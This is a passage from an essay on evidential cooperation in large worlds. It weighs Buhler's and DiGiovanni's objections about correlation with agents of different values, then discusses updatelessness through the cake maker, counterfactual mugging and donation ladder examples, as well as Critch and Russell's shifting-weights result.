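Oesterheld holds that our decisions about whether to cooperate correlate with those of agents whose values differ from ours. He appeals to what he calls the orthogonality of instrumental rationality and values, the idea that how well an agent reasons about achieving its goals doesn't determine what those goals are. A suffering reducer and an art lover can both understand the donation game, reject causal decision theory and notice that their choices are evidence about each other, since none of this reasoning refers to suffering or art.

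In *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred also expect agents to converge on similar ways of reasoning. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, successful agents should still resemble each other, because they will reason in ways that "win". Some of these agents would accept the case for cooperating with near-copies, think through its implications and arrive at something like ECL. They acknowledge that others contest this.

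The appeal to success is the weaker part of their argument. DiGiovanni argues in comments on the post *Winning isn't enough* that one can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. Ruling out options that are sure to do worse than others leaves many choices undecided, and doing what has worked before assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Cooperation with distant agents also brings no advantage in one's own world, so competition there wouldn't favour agents who practise it.

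Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of values and ways of reasoning are possible, so it doesn't imply that the two are statistically independent. A Catholic can speak any language, but an Italian speaker is more likely to be Catholic than a Thai speaker is, because people often get both their language and their religion from their upbringing.

### The case that correlated agents are like-minded or unpredictable

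Jim Buhler argues that something similar is true of values and decisions. His example is Alice, a young woman who wants to devote her career to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. A talk by Oesterheld convinces her of ECL, and she wonders whether to work instead for a compromise among the values of the agents she correlates with. Buhler accepts that in theory she should, but denies that she can find out what the compromise would contain. His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

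1. Two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have similar evidence.
2. Agents who meet all these conditions usually do so because they have similar origins.
3. Similar origins also tend to produce similar values.
4. The agents Alice correlates with are therefore not representative of superrational agents in general. Most of them roughly share her values, and she can hardly predict the values of the rest.
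5. If she acts on a guess about those values, she is much likelier to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade.
6. Her collective utility function should therefore probably not differ from her original one.

Buhler agrees that an agent can arrive at Alice's decision theory without sharing her values, but he thinks correlation requires much more. The other agent must also have information similar enough to Alice's and, given the same information, reach the same conclusion as she does about whether their decisions are correlated. How Alice responds to an argument may depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of whoever presents it. If two versions of her learn the same fact on different days and from different people, their resulting beliefs may not be correlated at all.

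To support the premise about origins, he compares minds with animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably do so because they have a common ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features, but this is much rarer. He thinks it is even rarer for agents of entirely different origin to meet all the conditions for correlation.

Even if many of Alice's correlates are like-minded, Buhler argues against assuming that the others resemble superrational agents in general. Buhler gives the example of Alix, who correlates with Alice but has different values. Only a few narrow paths could have led Alix to decide as Alice does, and her values must be consistent with one of them. It would be surprising if agents with every other value system were equally likely to take these paths. Alice would also have to know how many of her correlates are like Alix, and Buhler knows of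 no sensible way to estimate that.

She might try simulating her correlates to predict their values directly. He thinks the simulations would have to track the effects of tiny differences, and he doubts she would discover gains large enough to justify the simulations. Cruder simulations would be worse than none, partly because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote what others want.

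Buhler therefore recommends a "no-big-deal prior". Alice should assume that she serves her collective function best by doing what she would have done without considering ECL, until someone gives her a good reason to think otherwise. He doubts that anyone will. He mentions that Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, made a similar argument in a forum comment.

Buhler warned in 2023 that he was probably asserting his views more strongly than he held them. By the time he published the post, he disagreed with parts of it or thought they needed more justification. He was also amused that he had doubted ECL on these grounds while favouring other speculative projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary best guesses.

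### How much do similar origins matter?

The fragility of correlation supports Buhler's conclusion less than he suggests. If Alice's mood can break her correlation with her near-copies, it can also break her correlation with everyone else. If all her correlations weaken equally, she needs more agents to make up for her sacrifice, but a very large universe could contain enough of them. Fragility counts against cooperation only if it weakens her correlation with agents who have other values more than her correlation with agents who share hers.

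For simplicity, Buhler treats two agents' decisions as either correlated or not. He models Alice as playing a separate prisoner's dilemma against each agent in the multiverse, so she would make a new sacrifice in each game. If she makes only one sacrifice, as in the donation game, weak correlations matter much more than he allows.

His argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that correlated agents have similar origins, and the comparison with animals doesn't quite fit distant agents. They share no ancestor with Alice, except for agents in other branches of a quantum multiverse. Even her near-copies came to resemble her independently. The answer depends on whether more agents came to decide as she does through a history like hers or by some other route. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, although they have little else in common. The comparison favours Buhler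 if correlation requires similarity in nearly everything, and Oesterheld if it requires only a similar approach to one question.

Like-minded agents may also be so rare that they remain a minority of Alice's correlates even if each of them is far likelier than other agents to correlate with her. Let *f* be the like-minded share of all potential cooperators, and suppose that each like-minded agent counts *k* times as much as any other, because it is likelier to correlate with her or correlates more strongly. Their share of her correlates is then

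*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

The table shows how large *k* can be before cooperation stops being worthwhile. It compares Giles's compromise with Nguyen and Aldred's example, in which an agent either takes $1 for its own values or spreads $3 evenly over everyone's. Both columns leave out Alice's own sacrifice, which is negligible if she has enough correlates.

| Like-minded share of potential cooperators | Highest *k* with Giles's compromise | Highest *k* when cooperators spread $3 |
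| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 28 | 3.1 |
| One in a million | 286,000 | 3.0 |

Under Giles's compromise, cooperating agents' worlds score 3 by Alice's function however rare her values are. If few agents share her values, cooperation is therefore still worthwhile for her even if she has a very strong tendency to correlate with them. When cooperators instead spread $3 over everyone's values, she gets less from each cooperator the rarer her values are, and cooperation stops being worthwhile at a *k* of about three. For someone with very unusual values, similar origins would have to matter enormously to make cooperation not worthwhile under Giles's compromise, but a moderate effect is enough when cooperators spread the money.

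Which case is more realistic depends on how many goals a single world can serve at once. A compromise may satisfy ten value systems reasonably well, but it is hard to see how one could satisfy a million to the same degree. However, a commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* suggests that the total value cooperators can provide probably grows with the diversity of their values, an effect the $3 model omits.

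The one population we can observe provides some support for Buhler's view. He writes that some of the people urging others to act on ECL are researchers who work on preventing astronomical suffering, so in that small community, interest in ECL seems to correlate with particular values. But its members read one another's work, which can spread values along with arguments about decision theory. Distant agents have no such contact, so this community is weak evidence about their values.

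### Stronger correlation with those who share one's values

DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making under which agents should plausibly expect to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Cooperation could be a mistake even if agents with different values correlate somewhat. When cooperators spread $3 over everyone's values, counting like-minded agents four times as much as the others would be enough to make it one. He thinks his doubts probably apply even to advanced superintelligences, so they are unlikely to rest only on how much work the calculations take.

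Values could affect the correlation because an agent deciding whether to adopt a compromise asks whether it would benefit her original utility function. Suppose a suffering reducer finds that she would gain very little, hesitates, and decides to cooperate. Her decision is evidence about what other agents will do if their decisions are equally close, and many of those agents will be suffering reducers. It is much weaker evidence about an art lover for whom the same compromise is obviously good or obviously bad. This problem doesn't arise for pupils dividing 507 by 13, because the correct answer doesn't depend on their values.

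What an agent already knows about herself also matters. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* is a LessWrong thread about a different dispute in decision theory. In it, DiGiovanni says that as an evidential decision theorist, he would ask what consequences to expect given that his brain goes through the process of deciding to do X, and given everything else he knows, including his own reasoning about the decision.

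As in the chewing-gum case, such knowledge can reduce how much an agent learns from the decision itself. Alice may already know that she rejects causal decision theory and finds ECL persuasive. These facts may be evidence about agents with very different values, but that evidence is the same whichever option she chooses. Her choice adds evidence only about how agents get from such reasoning to a decision. If that step depends on temperament or on how much she cares about her goal, her choice will be better evidence about agents who closely resemble her than about others. But her choice may also become weaker evidence about all agents, including like-minded ones, so this supports DiGiovanni's conclusion only if her correlation with agents who have different values weakens more than her correlation with like-minded ones.

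Nguyen and Aldred accept the related limit that an agent who acts on correlations can plausibly cooperate only with others who also take them seriously. A commenter on their collection of objections and answers, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL), goes further, arguing that if you and X were similar until you started to act on ECL and X did not, that change may have broken the correlation. You therefore need reasons to think that the correlation still holds when you take it into account.

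Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio between the two strengths of correlation "highly contested" and don't take a joint position on it. Nguyen thinks we correlate strongly enough with agents who have different values for ECL to be worthwhile. When DiGiovanni shared his essay on LessWrong, he wrote that he thought it "basically holds up", subject to its disclaimers, but that readers could be thinking about more important subjects.

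### Are one's own values the safer guess?

Oesterheld writes that with our current knowledge it seems impractical to work out whether ECL favours or opposes mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty. But he rejects the objection that we should consider only our own values because we will never be sure enough how common any others are. He replies that we have no special reason to think our own are common. An agent who keeps her original utility function because she can't tell what others want still gives all the weight to one value system, without evidence that it is widespread. A commenter on the post *Acausal normalcy* goes further, arguing that each of us is one sample among countless others, so our own values should influence our actions only to a very minor degree.

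This is a good reply to someone who assumes that Alice's values are common in the universe. Buhler needs only the narrower claim that they are common among the agents Alice correlates with. Her values could be rare in the universe as a whole and still be the most common values in that group.

Alice also knows her own values far better than anyone else's. Suppose each civilisation in Giles's example put all its effort into one of the ten value systems, picked at random. If all ten were equally common, other worlds would still score 1.9 on average by Alice's function, as they do when everyone pursues their own goals. Her own world's score would fall from 10 to an average of 1.9, so she would lose overall. Giles's compromise does better because it serves all ten value systems at once. To find it, civilisations have to know what the ten value systems are, but not which civilisation has which.

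Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about the values of superrational agents, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. Buhler grants this, but they disagree about whether what is true of superrational agents in general is also true of the ones we correlate with. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that even if we can cooperate only with a narrow set of agents, their values might be roughly representative of a larger set that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that evolved and their digital descendants. This would be true if the conditions that make the set narrow had little to do with values, which Buhler denies in the case of Alix.

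### Can large numbers make up for few trading partners?

Buhler allows that Alice's gains might still be fairly large if she had enormously or infinitely many correlates, even if almost none of them had different values. In Giles's example, however, more correlates would only add to her losses if almost all of them shared her values. If 99% did, she would gain from a compromise only if each agent with different values brought her more than 99 times what she lost through each like-minded one. Buhler adds that there are probably counter-considerations he hasn't thought of.

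The number of agents can matter more if Alice is unsure who correlates with her. Nguyen and Aldred argue that an agent who doesn't know how large the universe is should focus on the possibility that it contains many agents, because her decision matters more if it does. One can apply the same reasoning to the breadth of correlation. Suppose Alice is 90% confident that she correlates only with a thousand like-minded agents. She gives a 10% chance to the view that she also correlates with a million agents whose values are typical, so that a tenth of them share hers. If all her correlates do as she does, she loses 7,000 through the thousand like-minded agents either way. On the broader view, the million others bring her 1.1 million. Cooperating is therefore worth

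0.1 × 1,100,000 − 7,000 = 103,000

to her in expectation, even though she thinks it 90% likely that she will lose.

With these probabilities, this result holds only if the agents added by the broader view outnumber the like-minded ones already included in the narrower view by about 64 to 1. A larger universe doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both groups. Buhler cites Treutlein for a possible wager in favour of assuming that one correlates with agents who have different values, though some of Gloor's arguments against it seemed compelling to him.

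### Do agents with different goals face the same decision?

Even if Alice and Alix reason alike, one may be choosing a career while the other is deciding how to govern a planet. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents can describe their options more abstractly. In one of their examples, an agent can clap her hands or do nothing. If clapping gives money to another agent, she should think of her options as giving money and keeping it, because agents with quite different options can describe theirs the same way.

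Distant agents could likewise ask whether to commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that many agents will find this commitment natural, that agents can make it, and that they are all in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. They also know of an argument in unpublished work that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant, but they think these differences reduce the value of cooperating without eliminating it. A commenter calls their optimism about the commitment a "huge crux" and finds it not totally implausible, but is unconvinced.

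Describing the decision abstractly removes the difference between choosing a career and governing a planet, but not differences in what the agents stand to gain. A civilisation whose values are widespread has less reason to make the commitment than one that depends on help from others, so one civilisation's commitment may still be weak evidence about the other's.

Correlations may also be one-sided. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice's decision influences Bob's in the evidential sense, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. If each agent helps the one they influence, Alice helps Bob, but Bob helps Charlie. If each helps the one who influences them, Alice helps Charlie and Bob helps Alice. Nguyen and Aldred therefore think Alice should help Charlie. To do so, she has to know the values of agents whose decisions influence hers. To estimate the effect on her own goals,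 she also has to know how her decision influences agents like Bob.

### No correlation, unknown correlation and costly knowledge

If Alice doesn't correlate at all with agents who have other values, she should keep her original utility function. In Giles's example, every switch she could expect would then happen in a like-minded world, and she would lose 7 from each. She might still have reason to coordinate with like-minded agents, but research into what others value would not help her. Neither critic of ECL claims that Alice has no correlates with different values. Buhler says he hasn't thought carefully enough about whether she has any, and DiGiovanni argues only that correlation with like-minded agents is plausibly much stronger.

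Alice's choice is harder if she correlates with some agents who have other values but can't tell whether cooperating would help or harm her on balance. Suppose she thinks the share of her correlates who are like-minded is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 40%, and she expects the same number of correlates whatever the share. The average share is 20%, so a switch is worth 0.2 to her on average, and she should cooperate if she has enough correlates. If the range is instead 0% to 100%, a switch is worth −2.5 on average and she should not cooperate.

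She may instead think she has no basis for any particular average. DiGiovanni defends imprecise credences, which replace a single probability with a range. Under maximality, one rule for acting on such ranges, an agent may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in the range. If Alice's range for the like-minded share is 10% to 40%, a switch is worth anything from 1.1 to −1.6, so she may either keep her original function or cooperate. Critics whom DiGiovanni quotes complain that maximality makes almost everything permissible.

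Keeping the original function has uncertain effects too. Nguyen and Aldred point out that if the universe is large and decisions correlate, our choices have unpredictable implications elsewhere whether or not we think about ECL. If Alice keeps her original function, that is also evidence about what Alix does. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with ignoring the correlations on the grounds that one only knows what to do without them, since this principle would require many other uncomfortable wagers. If the possible benefits and harms of cooperating balanced exactly, the certain sacrifice in Alice's own world would be a reason to keep her original function, but she would need evidence that they balance.

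The case for waiting is different if Alice could find out what her correlates value, but only by giving up a great deal. Buhler quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that attempts at multiverse-wide cooperation with our current understanding would probably look very misguided in hindsight. Carlsmith cites Nick Bostrom's image of a ladder of deliberation, on which an action looks good, then bad, then good again as one thinks further, and he suspects we are on an early rung. This is a reason not to act on today's estimates, but it doesn't rule out acting on better ones.

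Whether better estimates are worth the research also depends on how many agents would do it. Suppose the like-minded share is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, so that a switch is worth −0.25 on average. If all of Alice's correlates investigate and switch only when the share is 10%, each of them brings her 1.1 half the time, or 0.55 on average. But on average a quarter of them are like-minded, and the resources they use for research no longer go to her goal. If the research reduces what each civilisation achieves for its own goal by *x*, and research by the others doesn't affect her, she loses 0.25*x* per correlate. Investigating is then worthwhile if *x* is below 2.2, or about a fifth of the 10 that a civilisation can achieve for its own goal.

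A civilisation might have the resources to do that. Alice would have to devote much of her career to a question she is unlikely to settle alone, so the effort required is a better reason for her to keep her original utility function than for a civilisation that knows far more. Agents who can investigate with little effort don't have this reason, but if DiGiovanni is right, they may find that most of the agents they correlate with already share their values.

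## Should an agent keep to the collective function after learning that it loses by it?

An agent that studies distant civilisations may discover that its own goals are hard to promote almost anywhere. In that case, it gives more than it gets even if everyone cooperates. An agent that accepted the collective function before learning this has to decide whether to keep following it. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with two agents who are about to receive cake.

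### The remote-controlled cake maker

Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one neither has any cake, but they know that on day two each will get two buttons that control a distant machine. The first button sends 1 unit of cake to the agent that presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. Each agent can press only one button. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents will learn which when they get the buttons. They can't communicate, but they reason in the same way.

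Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and each agent values a unit of cake at 2 in its favourite flavour and 1 in the other. With no compromise, each agent sends itself 1 unit, worth 2 or 1 depending on the flavour, and 1.5 on average. If each always sends cake to the other, each gets 1.2 units, worth 2.4 or 1.2, and 1.8 on average.

They can do better with a collective function that gives both equal weight, *u*\* = *u*₁ + *u*₂. If the machine makes strawberry cake, agent 1 can add 2 to this sum by sending itself 1 unit, or 1.2 by sending 1.2 units to agent 2, so it keeps the cake. Agent 2 can add 1 by keeping its cake or 2.4 by sending it to agent 1, so it sends it. Agent 1 ends up with 2.2 units, worth 4.4, and agent 2 with nothing. If the machine makes vanilla cake, everything goes to agent 2. Each therefore expects

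0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.2.

| Policy | Agent 1's utility if strawberry | Agent 1's utility if vanilla | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each always sends to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

On day two the machine turns out to make vanilla. Under equal weights, agent 1 has to send its cake to agent 2 and gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without a compromise. Equal weights gave both agents the same expected gain on day one, but now only agent 2 gains.

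Oesterheld notes that 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ might seem a more natural collective function at this point. It gives a unit of vanilla a value of 2 whoever gets it, so each agent sends the larger amount to the other, and both get 20% more than they would alone. But if the agents expect to revise the weights like this whichever flavour comes up, their expected utility on day one is only 1.8 instead of 2.2. Both would therefore like to rule out, on day one, any revision on day two.

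Agent 1 also can't bring about the revision by itself. It presses the same button under the new weights as under the old ones, and it gains only if agent 2 starts sending cake too. Agent 2 would then get 2.4 instead of 4.4. If agent 2 refuses, agent 1 can only send its cake away for nothing or keep 1 unit.

### Losing a fair gamble and being exploited

Agent 1 gets nothing from a vanilla machine even if agent 2 is sincere. If agent 2 would have sent its cake to agent 1 had the flavour been strawberry, agent 1 has lost a fair gamble, in which it accepted a 50% chance of losing 1 for a 50% chance of gaining 2.4. If agent 2 would have kept the strawberry cake, it has exploited agent 1, which took the risk with no chance of the gain. In that case, agent 1's expected utility on day one was 1, compared with 1.5 if it had never compromised.

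When the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 keeps its cake whether it is following the collective function or its own, so agent 1 couldn't tell which even if it could watch agent 2. Agent 1's loss is therefore no evidence that anyone exploited it. Agent 1 needs to know what agent 2 would have done with strawberry cake, and for distant agents the best evidence may be what agent 1 itself does when it is the one that loses.

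The break-even condition for two agents applies here with a loss of 1 and a gain of 2.4. Since the loss and the gain are equally likely to arise, committing to equal weights on day one is worthwhile if the correlation strength is above 1/2.4, or about 0.42. Agent 1 could discover that the commitment was a mistake by learning that agent 2 reasons quite differently, but learning the flavour shows only that agent 1 was unlucky.

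### The case for keeping to the earlier weights

Oesterheld argues that an agent should do what it would have committed itself to before it learned its position. He uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

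0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

Updateless agents still respond to what they learn. If an apple tastes foul, they throw it away, because the best policy before tasting it was to throw away foul apples and eat good ones. They act differently from other agents only when responding to information would have made the whole policy worse. The flavour in the cake maker example is information of this kind.

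Philosophers discuss the same problem under the name of binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that a decision theory is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this view, agent 1's trouble on day two is that it could not bind itself on day one. Meacham rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He argues that an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and that good results there don't excuse bad advice in the original one.

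His point is that other rules avoid the bad results without any binding. One of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, evaluates complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision the agent might face. In its evidential version, the value of a strategy *S* is

Σ P₀(*w* | *S*) × *u*₀(*w*),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and *u*₀ are the agent's initial beliefs and utilities. The agent then takes whatever act the best strategy specifies for its present situation. In the cake maker, following equal weights whatever the flavour scores 2.2, and always keeping the cake scores 1.5. Agent 1 should therefore send its vanilla cake away, even if it made no plan or promise on day one. (The causal version of the rule treats agent 2's behaviour as fixed, so it recommends keeping the cake.)

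Meacham also asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself to an agent choosing which theory to follow. Ordinary EDT sometimes would not, as in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Someone who follows EDT takes both boxes whatever she sees in them, so the predictor leaves the million out of the first box and she usually gets $1,000. Someone who would take only the first box whatever she saw usually gets the million. Before seeing the boxes, the follower of EDT would therefore prefer to be disposed to take only the first. The two cake agents are in the same position on day one if they expect to revise their weights on day two.

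He briefly sketches an extension that coordinates different agents. Each agent works out which combination of strategies for all possible agents would be best by its own utilities, then does its part. For agent 1, the best combination is the one in which everyone always sends cake to agent 1, so under this rule it keeps its cake. Agents with different goals would still need to settle on a collective function first.

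### If the agent never chose the policy

Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness relies on commitments that an agent would have made if it had reasoned correctly all along. He mentions justifications that don't require earlier reasoning about commitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established. Suppose agent 1 first hears of the collective function on day two, when it already knows the machine makes vanilla. Sending its cake away lowers its original utility by 1. Its decision to send the cake may be good evidence that agent 2 would have given up strawberry cake, but there is no strawberry cake for agent 1 to receive.

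Meacham considers the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable given its current beliefs. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the complaint is circular. He says we should instead compare the theories by how plausible their verdicts are. That is fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because it isn't obviously plausible that agent 1 should give away its cake for nothing. His rule also leaves open which beliefs count as initial. The agent's first beliefs in life seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, which agent 1 may never have held.

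I think the objection succeeds when there is only one machine and agent 1 cares only about what actually happens, but it is much weaker in a large universe. Suppose there are a million such pairs of agents, half with strawberry machines and half with vanilla ones, and agent 1 wants all agents with its tastes to be well fed. Agent 1 and its counterparts with vanilla machines each give up 1 by keeping to equal weights. But agent 1's decision is also evidence about what the agents who prefer vanilla but have strawberry machines will do, since they too lose by keeping to equal weights. Each of them that does so adds 2.4 to agent 1's original utility. Agent 1 can therefore take its machine's flavour fully into account and still have an ordinary evidential reason to send the cake, unless it correlates more than 2.4 times as strongly with the losing agents who share its tastes as with those who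 prefer vanilla.

An agent therefore needs updatelessness only when it learns that it loses nearly everywhere, as it would if every machine in the universe made vanilla. Oesterheld doubts that this will happen often, because revising the weights substantially would require broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions that cooperators face throughout the multiverse and how those decisions affect each value system. He thinks it is important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they gain such knowledge, in case they ever do.

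Gloor is more sceptical in the CLR post on cooperation heuristics. He gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had agreed on a rule before either knew which brother he would be, they might have given the hungrier one the larger share. But agents with different values may never have been ignorant of which side they would be on. Even someone who has thought little about an updateless compromise probably has a rough idea of whether it would favour her values. As with range normalisation, if she chooses it because it favours her, her choice is poor evidence of what those it harms will choose.

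In the cake maker example, a modest asymmetry is enough to cause this problem. If *p* is the probability that the machine will make an agent's favourite flavour, equal weights give that agent an expected utility of 4.4*p*. Always sending cake to each other gives it 1.2 + 1.2*p*, and no compromise gives it 1 + *p*. The agent prefers equal weights to always sending only if *p* is above 37.5%, and prefers them to no compromise only if *p* is above about 29%. An agent that suspects on day one that the machine makes the wrong flavour may therefore refuse to commit.

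Gloor also doubts that people could follow through once they learned that they were losing. Meacham's rule has a similar weakness. He admits that, under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar even if she expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. An agent that adopts equal weights but expects to abandon them after bad news has little reason to think that its counterparts would keep to them. It could try to make the commitment irreversible by changing its preferences, but that would carry its own risks.

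Despite these doubts, Gloor thinks it may be reasonable for an agent to make a conditional commitment now: if it later concludes that an earlier commitment to be updateless would have been rational, it will act as though it had made that commitment.

### How cooperation unravels on a ladder

Knowing one's position harms an agreement between two agents in the cake maker case, and it can destroy cooperation among any number of agents in Oesterheld's donation ladder. In the ladder, the players form a long line, and each can give $5 to the next player (cooperate) or $2 to herself (defect). The first player cannot receive $5 from anyone, and the last player has no one to give it to.

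If 100 players in a line reason alike and don't know their positions, each has a 99% chance of not being first, so she expects $4.95 if they all cooperate and $2 if they all defect. With weaker correlation, cooperating is still better if the correlation strength is above about 0.4.

Now suppose each player knows her own position. No. 1 defects because she gets $2 if she defects and nothing if she cooperates, whatever her choice implies about the others. No. 2 can predict this, so she knows that cooperating won't bring her anything from No. 1, and she defects too. No. 3 can predict No. 2's choice, and so on through No. 100. No. 42, for example, defects only because she has thought about the 41 players before her. All 100 end up with $2, although 99 of them would have had $5 if everyone had cooperated.

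Excusing No. 1 from cooperating wouldn't solve the problem, because No. 2 would then have nobody to benefit her, and whoever cooperates first has to give without any prospect of receiving. If the players are updateless, No. 1 cooperates because that is the policy she would have chosen before she knew her place. She loses $2, but the others don't exploit her if each of them would have done the same in her place. However, she may have learned that she was first as soon as she heard of the game, in which case there was never a time when she could have accepted the gamble without knowing her place.

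The players can also preserve cooperation by not following the argument to its end. Oesterheld suggests that No. 1 and No. 2 could hardly avoid noticing that their positions are special. Someone further down might reason only that the player before her is in nearly the same situation and will probably choose as she does. If others with similar numbers reason this way, they benefit each other. This solution is fragile because any of them could think a little longer and defect.

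Knowing other players' choices can do similar damage. In another of his examples, a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly tells each player in the donation game that 18 of the 19 others will defect. This takes away their reason to cooperate, so they defect and make the prediction come true. If they had all committed to cooperating whatever the postal worker said, they could have expected to hear that more of the others would cooperate.

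Oesterheld applies the ladder to civilisations of unequal power. A civilisation that meets a weaker one could destroy it and take its resources. As long as neither knows how many stronger civilisations there are, the stronger one's decision to spare the weaker is evidence that civilisations more powerful than itself will spare it. If the most powerful civilisation learned its rank, it would be in No. 1's position and would have no such reason to be friendly unless it was updateless. Most distant agents know far less about their rank, so unravelling is less of a threat to them.

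### When the parties start with different beliefs

The cake agents agreed on day one that both flavours were equally likely. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when parties disagree about such probabilities, a fixed weighted sum of their utilities may not be what they should agree on in the first place. The paper considers parties who jointly choose a policy for an agent, such as a robot or a company, that will act for all of them.

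In their example, a robot divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

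0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has weight 1 − *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to him scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake whenever *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the cake's colour. Above 2/3 it always gives Alice everything, and below 1/3 it always gives Bob everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, one person never gets more than 20.

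Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and adjusts the weights as observations come in. If party *j* starts with a weight of *w*ⱼ, its weight after the observations *o* is

*w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(*o*),

where Pⱼ(*o*) is the probability that the party's initial beliefs gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 0.9 : 0.1 in her favour, and she gets all of it.

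Weaker disagreements take longer to have an effect. Suppose the robot divides a series of cakes, and Alice thinks each has a 60% chance of being red while Bob thinks 40%. If the first cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 1.5 to 1, which gives her 60% of the weight, and the robot still splits the cake. If the second is also red, the ratio rises to 2.25 to 1, which gives her about 69%, and she gets the whole second cake.

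If both parties start with the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes and Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is correct. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) calls fixed weights inadequate for parties whose beliefs differ.

Letting the weights shift can reverse the outcome in the cake maker example. Suppose each agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that the machine will make its favourite flavour. Each then expects 1.2 with no compromise, 1.44 if they always send their cake to each other, and only 0.88 with fixed equal weights. Now suppose the weights start equal but can shift. If the machine makes vanilla, they become 4 : 1 in favour of agent 1, which had thought vanilla likelier. Agent 1 then gets all 2.2 units, though it likes vanilla less. If the machine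 makes strawberry, agent 2 gets all the cake. Each agent therefore expects 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, the most under any of these policies.

At most one of them can be right about the odds. If both flavours are equally likely, this policy gives each agent only 1.1 on average, less than it would have had with no compromise. Alice and Bob's bet also gives them less, a total of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake would give them 40. These policies are Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs, and the extra gain they expect comes from their disagreement. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own as far as they wish to. Distant agents would have to guess each other's beliefs, unless they can assume a common prior, as Treutlein's bargaining model does.

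Shifting weights don't free the losing party from its agreement either, because the parties agree in advance on how the weights will change. Critch and Russell note that contracts containing implicit bets help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Alice and Bob have a robot to divide the cake for them, but a distant agent whose predictions fail would have to reduce the weight of its own goals without anyone to make it do so.

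## Does it help to change one's preferences rather than only one's policy?

An agent can act on the collective function and still keep its own goals, as the suffering reducer does when she founds a society full of art that she doesn't value. It could instead change what it wants, and then nothing would tempt it to defect. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asks whether a self-interested person who could choose her preferences would want a conscience. He answers that she would, provided that others can detect it at a reasonable cost. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is an advantage when people are looking for someone to trust. The tastes that emerge in Frank's model bind people to acts that will later seem unattractive, such as keeping a promise after receiving payment for it.

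The cost of detection matters because people check whether a partner has a conscience only when they have reason to doubt it. Suppose pairs of people play the game in which each either keeps $3 or gives the other $6, and a person with a conscience can pay $0.60 to find a partner who also has one. If she doesn't search, she risks losing $6 to a cheat, so searching is worth $0.60 only if cheats make up more than a tenth of the population. Below that share, nobody searches, so cheats earn more than honest people and become more common.

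### When others can see the change

The blog post *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* has two players first choose their utility functions and then play, each knowing which function the other chose. Under their original functions, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. When choosing, each player can acquire a distaste for betraying a cooperator, which lowers that player's payoff for defecting alone from 6 to 4.

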